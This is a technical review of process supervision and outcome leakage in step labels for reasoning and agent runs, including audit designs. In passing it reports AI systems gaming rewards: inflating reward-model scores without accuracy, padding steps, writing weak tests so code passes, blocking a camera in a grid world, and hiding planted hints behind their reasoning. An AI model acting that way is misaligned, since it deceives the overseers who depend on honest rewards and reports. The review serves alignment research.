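The best result so far comes from TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A model writes a step-by-step assessment of a solution and is rewarded only for its final prediction of the outcome. Using 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above every other trained PRM in the comparison. The improvement depended on the written reasoning, since a related model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned first but 0.7 when it gave only the labels.

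The paper includes a proof of when this should work. Let D be the outcome, Y the correct step labels, Z the model's written reasoning and R its internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate P_e, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

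Suppose the outcome looks like a coin toss at first sight (1 bit of uncertainty), the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels nearly determine the outcome (0.1 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the first impression leaves only 0.5 bits of uncertainty, the bound is slightly negative and guarantees nothing, because the model can predict the outcome from that impression and write anything about the steps.

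Something like this may have happened in one training run. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. A version that had learned to reason at length improved at both. The researchers suggest that the first model found a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong. They did not identify the shortcut, so the run is only tentative evidence that the model relied on the solution's ending instead of checking its steps.

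TIPS was less successful with agents. On AgentProcessBench, the same 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even though none of the steps it took may be wrong.

A high ProcessBench score also doesn't prove that a whole-solution scorer ignores the answer. Nearly every solution with a wrong answer contains an error, so a scorer that uses the answer to decide whether to look for one will do well on the benchmark. But it would tend to miss wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

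### Policies trained on step rewards

Reinforcement learning can exploit a scorer's errors more than best-of-N selection can, because the policy can move towards whatever the scorer overrates. In the most extreme case, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with PRM scores as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model of this size can solve few AIME problems anyway, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in reward without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise to style.

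With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while with the Qwen PRM it wrote very little and so avoided making errors. The researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the Qwen PRM, which favors taking fewer risks and writing fewer steps. Neither behavior requires leaked information, so the experiment shows that the policy exploited step scores, but not that leakage was the cause.

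Uesato and colleagues provide a counterexample. They repeatedly chose the policy's best solution out of 96 and trained the policy to imitate it. Starting from a policy that had learned only from a few examples in its prompt, they found a wrong step in 5.5% of the trained policy's correct-answer solutions when they chose by ORM score, and in 12.4% when they chose by final answer alone. A scorer trained on outcomes therefore improved the reasoning. However, their method limits how far the policy can move in each round, and value and validity mostly agree on the problems they used.

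Rewards that use the reference answer directly raise a more specific worry. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step for raising the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous maximum. Writing ℓₖ for the log-probability of the correct answer after step k, with ℓ₀ for its value before the first step, the reward amounts to

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest of ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁).

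The rule is meant to stop redundant later steps from earning credit. The invented figures below, for a correct solution to the pen problem, show what happens if the policy guesses the answer first.

| Step | Probability of "5" | Reward | Probability of "5" after an early guess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | | 0.10 | |
| "p is probably 5" | (not written) | | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0 |
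| 5p + 6 = 31 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5p = 25 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0 |
| p = 5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The total is about 2.3 either way, because the gains add up to the difference between the highest and the starting log-probability. But nearly all of it is credited to the guess, and none to the algebra. The method also shifts the penalty for length onto steps that contribute little. This penalises padding, but it also gives a policy that can guess the answer an incentive to state it early and drop the derivation. That incentive is a prediction from the formula, and it applies only to problems on which the policy can guess well, since the method also rewards correct answers.

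Padding can also develop without an answer key. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), each sentence of a model's reasoning earned +1 if a source text supported it and −1 otherwise. The model learned to pad its reasoning with correct sentences that added no information. The researchers then added a penalty based on comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one. Padding in a trained policy is therefore weak evidence that its rewards leaked the answer.

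Yu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *CRoS* that rewards based on cutting a model's reasoning short can make that reasoning less informative. The idea is that if reasoning matters, removing part of it should change the answer. One such reward, Early Answering, checks whether the answer changes after a cut, and another, CIR, measures the change in the answer's probability. The researchers added each to the usual reward for a correct answer and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of logic puzzles and games.

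| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on new tasks | Average tokens of reasoning | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 1,890 | 52% |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 350 | 41% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 31% |
| CRoS, which shuffles the steps | 46.8% | 1,762 | 54% |

With the two truncation rewards, fewer than a third of the responses explicitly derived their answer. These rewards measure how much the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to put less useful information into its reasoning, so its answers relied more on guesswork and changed more easily after a cut. CRoS instead shuffles the reasoning steps without removing any content and compares the answer's probability before and after.

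They also inserted one sentence that revealed the answer at different points in otherwise unchanged reasoning. The Early Answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the sentence's position, while the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. If a reward varies this much with the answer's position, a policy can increase it by moving the answer as well as by improving the reasoning.

Some of the trained models also justified answers they had taken from hints that the researchers planted in the problems. When a hint changed the answer, the model trained with the outcome reward alone acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 18.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% after adding Early Answering and 34.0% after adding CRoS. A model trained with another reward, which inserts errors into the reasoning, sometimes derived the right expression and then wrote down a wrong result that matched the hint.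 However, the model trained with CRoS also followed misleading hints more often and refused fewer unanswerable questions.

All of these rewards apply to whole responses, and only correct responses earn them, so they are not step labels. They show that a policy can score well on a measure of the link between reasoning and answer without reasoning better. We can reasonably infer that step rewards computed from a known answer have the same weakness. The closest direct evidence comes from Setlur and colleagues, whose policy learned to keep rephrasing the question because a strong prover could still solve it.

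### Approval that ignores what happens next

Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for process supervision. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction has a reason to steer them towards easily satisfied preferences, and a more capable agent might take control of the feedback itself. If evaluators instead judge each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage that action.

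The argument fails if the evaluator's judgement depends on what happened later. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Its programs pass strict tests 60% of the time and weak tests 95% of the time. Rewarding the agent only for passing teaches it to write weak tests. A reviewer who reads the tests before the program exists might score strict ones 0.9 and weak ones 0.2, which teaches the agent to write strict tests.

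Now suppose the reviewer waits for the result, and the final approval is

(1 − λ) × (judgement of the tests) + λ × (1 if the program passed, otherwise 0).

Weak tests earn more on average only when λ is above two-thirds, so the result would have to influence this reviewer heavily. But if the agent's weak tests look nearly as good as strict ones and would earn 0.8, a λ of 0.23 is enough. A slight dependence on outcomes is therefore most dangerous where the evaluator struggles to recognise bad actions, which is also where evaluators are most likely to look at the outcome.

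Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method around this idea, called *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, with no credit for rewards at later steps. The immediate reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then code. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA largely prevented this. In another, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to deliver one box, but ordinary training taught it to block a camera to deliver more.

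MONA prevents these strategies by removing the reward for planning beyond what the overseer approves, but this can also make the policy miss good steps that the overseer underrates. Suppose an unusual first step leads to success 90% of the time and a conventional one 70% of the time, but the overseer rates them 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the better step from its results. A policy trained with MONA will keep taking the conventional step, and succeed 20 percentage points less often, until the overseer's forecasts improve. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that a program can optimise a computer chip's layout for measured power and area, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge.

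*Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues call a particularly pure form of process supervision, deals with actions that corrupt the feedback directly. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy π, carries out one of them, a, and asks for approval of the other, q. Suppose the recorded approval is A(q) + c(a), where A is the overseer's honest judgement and c is the corruption caused by the action carried out. The average update is then

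E[∇ log π(q) · A(q)] + E[∇ log π(q)] · E[c(a)].

The second term is zero for the same reason that a baseline independent of the action does not bias training.

For example, suppose the overseer's true approval is 0.6 for ordinary work and 0.2 for tampering, but tampering adds 0.5 to whatever approval the system records. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, tampering scores 0.7 and ordinary work scores 0.6. If it asks about a separate action and tampers half the time, both actions gain 0.25 on average, so ordinary work scores 0.85 and tampering scores 0.45. The protection is weaker if tampering replaces every approval with a perfect score. The gap never reverses, but in this example it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, and it disappears if the agent always tampers.

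Decoupling stops an action from influencing its own approval, but it doesn't remove every kind of hindsight. Suppose the agent fixing the missing last row opens csv_writer.py but asks for approval of a different action, opening export_options.py. If the judge answers after reading the whole run, including the repair, they may give the options file a −1 even though it was a sensible place to look. The agent hasn't tampered with anything, and the judge's mistake comes from a fact that was already true before the run began. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to answer before reading the rest of the run.

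## How to test labels for leakage and prevent it

A developer usually cannot tell from a label alone whether the labeller relied on the ending. A labeller might give −1 to opening export_options.py because they thought the file was an unlikely place to search, or because they had already read the repair. To find out which, the developer needs a second label for the same step from a labeller who differs only in what they know about the ending.

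### Changing what the labeller sees

The simplest test compares labels made from the prefix alone (*blind* labels) with labels made from the full run. Different people or fresh sessions of the same judge model make the two sets. Because the full run reveals all the later information together, this test can't show which part of it affected the labels.

A difference in presentation can also look like leakage. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini under-rated steps that were long or came late in a solution. A judge that labels a whole solution in one pass might therefore mark down a late step because of its position. Both prompts should ask about a single marked step.

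The judge can change between the two rounds of labeling. When *trajectory-judge* repeated an August test in October, a judge that read only the agents' final replies caught far fewer faults in the same input. For some fault types, the share it caught fell by up to 54 percentage points. A developer who collected blind labels in August and full-run labels in October could have mistaken this drop for an effect of showing the judge how the runs ended. It is safest to collect both sets of labels at the same time.

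A sharper test gives labellers the same prefix with different endings. The developer samples rollouts from the prefix until one succeeds and one fails, then gives each complete run to a different labeller. Both runs are real, so neither labeller is deceived. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues used a similar design in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022). Groups of doctors discussed the same patient's case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

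Swapping endings doesn't detect leakage of information that both endings reveal. For example, successful and failed continuations of the coding run may both show that the fault is in csv_writer.py, and both labellers may then mark down the search of the other file. The test is also impractical when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails from a given prefix.

### Giving the judge a false answer

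A developer can isolate the influence of the answer key by giving the judge a wrong answer and presenting it as correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning steps in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They identified which solutions contained an error, and where the first error occurred, using physicists' annotations and a debate between language models. Of the solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a wrong step.

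Eight judge models looked for errors with and without the true answer, and seven of them also received false answers.

| Solutions | What the judges received | Change in the share they flagged, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The true answer instead of none | +30 |
| Right answer, wrong step | The true answer instead of none | −8 (95% interval −20 to +3) |
| Wrong answer | The solution's own answer, presented as correct, instead of the true one | −66 |
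| Wrong answer | The solution's own answer, presented as correct, instead of none | −39 |
| No errors | A wrong answer, presented as correct, instead of the true one | +58 |

The true answer helped the judges find errors only where the solution's answer was wrong. A false answer that matched the solution made them overlook errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a judge had located the first error exactly without being given an answer. The judges passed only 2 of these solutions as error-free when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one.

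The solutions without errors are the most worrying for step labels, because a judge that believes the answer is wrong will evidently find a step to blame even when every step is correct. When a false answer led judges to flag one of these solutions, they usually blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion (165 of 199 cases).

These figures measure how strongly the judges rely on the answer, not how often labels made with a true answer are wrong. A judge told that an answer is certainly correct has good reason to trust it. But false answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 reference answers and judged 16 to be wrong or physically defective. Their result for right answers with wrong steps is less certain, because it rests on 24 solutions and the people who identified the errors knew the answers.

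A judge can also pass this test for the wrong reason. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges of question answering often disregard a reference that conflicts with their prior knowledge. A judge told that a pen costs 7 dollars may ignore the claim because it can do the algebra, yet still rely on a true answer when a problem is too hard for it. False answers should therefore be plausible. Yeadon and colleagues used wrong answers that other models had given to the same question.

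### Revealing the run in stages

Developers can identify which later event changes a label by showing the judge a little more of the run each time. Liu and colleagues did this for 2,849 actions in 167 runs from the simulated household. They ranked the actions in each run by the scores the judge gave when it saw only the prefix, then measured how far each action moved from that rank when the judge saw more. The average shift was 1.95 places when the judge also saw the observation that the action produced, and 3.30 places when it saw the complete run. A developer who wants to know whether a choice was reasonable at the time should therefore test the effect of that observation separately from the effect of the rest of the run.

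In one run, the agent's task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it first put the mug there cold. The table shows the judge's scores for whether three of the agent's actions helped.

| What the judge saw | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | Go to the microwave | Open the microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the action | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Its observation too | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
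| A quarter of the remaining run | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Half of it | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| All of it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The score for opening the microwave jumped when the judge was shown the agent later heating the mug. Comparing scores with and without the later steps shows when a label changes, but not whether the new label is better. It also misses the influence of an ending that the judge had already predicted from the prefix.

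### An audit of 200 steps

Suppose a developer wants to know whether validity labels depend on the outcome. The developer picks one step from each of 200 problems and samples one successful and one failed continuation from each step. Four labellers judge every step independently. Two see only the prefix, one sees the successful run, and one sees the failed run. The results below are invented.

| | Blind labels agree | Blind labels differ | Total |
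|---|---|---|---|
| Same label with both endings | 140 | 14 | 154 |
| Label flips with the ending | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The label flips with the ending for 46 steps, but two blind labellers also disagree on 24. The excess is (46 − 24)/200, or 11 percentage points. Both counts come from the same steps, so the uncertainty depends on the 36 steps where only the ending pair differs and the 14 where only the blind pair does:

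standard error = √{[(36 + 14)/200 − ((36 − 14)/200)²] / 200} ≈ 0.034.

The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 18 percentage points, so chance disagreement is an unlikely explanation.

The baseline matters because even careful labellers often disagree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators disagreed 14% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and 57% of the time on the exact step. For failed agent runs, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that independent experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) on the step where the failure began.

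Blind labellers are an imperfect baseline because they may disagree more than two labellers who have seen the same ending, in which case the excess understates the leakage. Comparing the directions of the flips avoids this problem. Suppose 35 of the 46 flipped steps were accepted with the successful ending and rejected with the failed one, and the other 11 were the reverse. Chance alone should divide the flips about evenly. The net difference is 24 steps, or 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 18.

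Taking many steps from each solution would save work but make the result less certain. *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, contains 1,860 labelled steps from 200 solutions. If the 200 audited steps came from 20 solutions, ten from each, and results within a solution had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The interval for the excess would then run from just below 0 to 22 points. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole problems, as Yeadon and colleagues did.

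### When a flip is a correction

A step is equally valid whichever ending follows it, so if the label flips between endings, at least one of the two labels is wrong. A change from a blind label to an informed one is harder to interpret, because the ending may have helped the labeller notice a real error.

Checking steps with an independent proof can settle whether their labels leak hindsight. Suppose a proof checker shows that 150 of the 200 steps are valid and 50 are not.

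| | First blind labeller | Successful ending | Failed ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 135 (90%) | 144 (96%) | 132 (88%) |
| Invalid steps accepted | 25 (50%) | 30 (60%) | 18 (36%) |
| Wrong labels | 40 | 36 | 36 |

In the table, labellers accepted 60% of invalid steps after a success and 36% after a failure. The steps are the same in both columns, so this difference is leakage. A simple count of changed labels would make the ending's effect look small. The labeller who saw the failed ending might differ from the first blind labeller on 28 steps, with 16 corrections and 12 new errors, which is hardly more than the 24 disagreements between the blind labellers.

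Steps that are easy to prove right or wrong are usually also easy for labellers to check, so the ending influences their labels least. An audit of proved steps may therefore understate leakage. Planting faults, as in trajectory-judge, can extend the test to agents' runs. A developer can also check a claimed decisive error, as *ReCast* (2026) defines it, by replaying the run from that point with a better action to see whether it succeeds. Several replays are better than one, which may succeed by luck. Even if the replays succeed, the original action may have been reasonable.

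The microwave scores look like a correction, because the task called for a heated mug and the judge could see from the prefix alone why opening the microwave would help. Liu and colleagues also used the judge's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy completed 82.9% of the household tasks when the judge had seen full runs and 78.3% when the judge had seen only prefixes. In a simulated shop, the figures were 71.4% and 66.6%. Seeing the full runs made these labels more useful for training, where the question was whether an action had helped. The experiment did not test whether the labels judged actions fairly given what the agent knew at the time.

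### Audits from related tasks

The most thorough audit of this kind is *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (September 2026), the study of search systems with memory. It replayed each old query twice, changing only whether the memory could include later queries. Including all later queries raised recall by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points across 12 settings. The memory in this test made searches worse, and a developer who used the contaminated results would have underestimated the harm by between a third and a half.

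The researchers then varied how many later queries the memory could draw on, from 10 to 500. Ten were enough to raise recall when similar queries arrived close together, but had no clear effect when the order was random. Even 500 produced only 42% of the full gain in one collection but 96% in another, so no look-ahead distance was generally safe. The same would probably apply to step labels, since an error may have consequences one step later or fifty.

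*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested where to cut a recording. Its benchmark contains first-person videos of everyday tasks, and models have to identify what the person is trying to do, why, and what comes next. On 508 samples, the paper compared the official cut, just before the result of the action, with a cut half a second earlier and two later cuts.

| Where the video ends | Immediate goal | Purpose in the wider task | Next action |
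|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before the official cut | 45.6 | 51.9 | 35.6 |
| Official cut | 49.8 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| After the result is visible | 57.6 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| After the next action begins | 55.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Seeing the result helped most with questions about the immediate goal, and seeing the next action helped most with predicting that action. This pattern is better evidence of leakage than a general improvement, because longer videos might help with every question. Reviewers found the official cut in the right place in 94.2% of the samples they checked, so even a carefully placed cut needs an audit.

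For driving data, *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) proposes showing annotators a video that stops when the original instruction was given, then asking whether a label written after the drive could have been justified at that moment. Four people have written such labels, but the comparison results are still pending. The proposed question has the same weakness as the second model's check in StepSafe, because annotators see a suggested label. Asking them to write their own label from the shortened video would avoid this. The recordings also contain instructions that people and navigation apps gave before each turn, so later labels can be compared with them, which most step-label datasets don't allow.

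A fourth audit shows why deleting the outcome may not prevent leakage. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examined diagnostic benchmarks built from hospital records. Four language models identified the diagnosis in 25.4% of cases from information recorded at arrival, and in 39.7% from summaries that a model had written from the later record. Removing the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because arrival records lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. But a writer who knows the diagnosis may also favor symptoms that point to it. Similarly, deleting "all tests passed" from a coding run could leave many other clues that the run succeeded.

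None of these four audits covers labels on reasoning steps. The experiment by Yeadon and colleagues does, but it tests judge models' verdicts on physics solutions rather than the human or machine labels in an existing training set.

### Collecting labels in order

The easiest precaution is to state in the labelling instructions what the label should measure. The prompt for *OPV* (2025), a model that checks long solutions, includes an instruction to consider the entire solution because an apparent mistake may be corrected later. Under that instruction, a label can properly change with the ending, so it would be a poor measure of whether the original step was valid. The prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) leaves out the ending and shows only the question, the earlier steps and the current one. However, it also calls for a judgement of whether the step is close to the best approach,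 which a developer should store separately from validity.

Instructions to ignore information can't replace hiding it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tells labellers "Do not retro-justify from the ground truth", but someone who has seen the answer may still do so. Language models have particular trouble with such rules. The models in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) mentioned Twitter's later sale and new name when asked to describe the company as of May 2015, and stronger models leaked more. For the same reason, a judge that learned a public problem's answer in training is not fully blind to it, even when the prompt omits it. New or altered problems reduce this risk, but someone has to write them.

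Developers should also record everything each labeller saw, including any answer, reference solution, earlier labels or notes. For judge models, they should record the version and date too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a hint about success or failure, such as a previous reviewer's note, could reverse the verdict of a judge that could inspect the agent's work directly. Simple countermeasures did not reliably prevent this. Keeping the record takes little effort, and without it nobody can later separate blind labels from informed ones.

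The strongest protection is to show a run one step at a time and lock each label before revealing the next step. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) expresses the ordering as C₁ ≥ C₂ ≥ … ≥ C_T, where Cₜ is 1 if an expert labels stage t and 0 otherwise, so a stage can be labelled only if all earlier stages have been. This ordering alone doesn't hide later steps or prevent changes to earlier labels, so the labelling software must do both.

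*DialFork* (2026) used locked answers to study assistants that depart from a set procedure. Its annotators answered three questions about each conversation in a fixed order and could not change an answer after seeing the next question. But they learned the true answer after each conversation, so they might have learned to recognise how the researchers had built the test. Revealing the true answers only after the last conversation would prevent this, though annotators would lose useful feedback.

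Locking can also hide only some of the information from annotators. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own marking criteria before seeing a model's answer, and marked the answer before seeing the automatic score. This kept the automatic score from influencing their marking, but the reference solution still could, because they could read it throughout.

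Labelling steps in order need not take people much longer, because they read the run once either way. But a judge model may have to reread each prefix from the start. If it can't reuse earlier computation, it would read about 4.3 million tokens for an agent run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At the price Liu and colleagues list for their judge, this would cost about 18 cents instead of half a cent. A larger judge would cost far more, and a developer could then label prefixes for only a sample of runs.

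Lower accuracy is the more serious drawback of blind labelling. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one step in 46% of flawless 12-step solutions. Blind labellers also miss errors that become obvious later. But reading in order is not always worse. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* found that, on the hand-built agent runs in Who&When, judges that read step by step were best at naming the decisive step, while judges that read the entire record were best at naming the responsible agent. However, the human labels in this comparison also contain hindsight.

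A developer can still use later information by storing a second, informed label in a separate field. Yeadon and colleagues had judges give a blind verdict, without the true answer, then showed them that verdict and the answer and let them revise. The judges located the first error in 41.8% of faulty solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% without it. But they also withdrew some correct objections to solutions with right answers, and those objections would have been lost if the revised verdicts had overwritten the blind ones.

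The blind judgement should be made before the labeller sees the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), people who already knew an outcome lowered their estimates of its probability when asked to judge as if they did not know it. People can therefore set aside some of what they know, but their lowered estimates may not match those they would have given before learning the outcome.

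A developer with both fields can use informed labels to debug failed runs and blind labels to train a validity scorer. The developer can also add an informed correction to the training set if someone confirms the error from the prefix alone. Keeping only steps where both labels agree is simpler but, like consensus filtering, changes which steps remain.

A scorer meant for use during a run should see only prefixes in testing. Huang and colleagues applied this rule to a language model they compared with their failure monitor, telling it that it saw only "the observed prefix, not future steps". For the test to be valid, its labels should also be blind or independently proved. With such labels, reporting results separately for successful and failed runs would show whether a scorer finds errors well in failed runs but misses them when the final answer is right.
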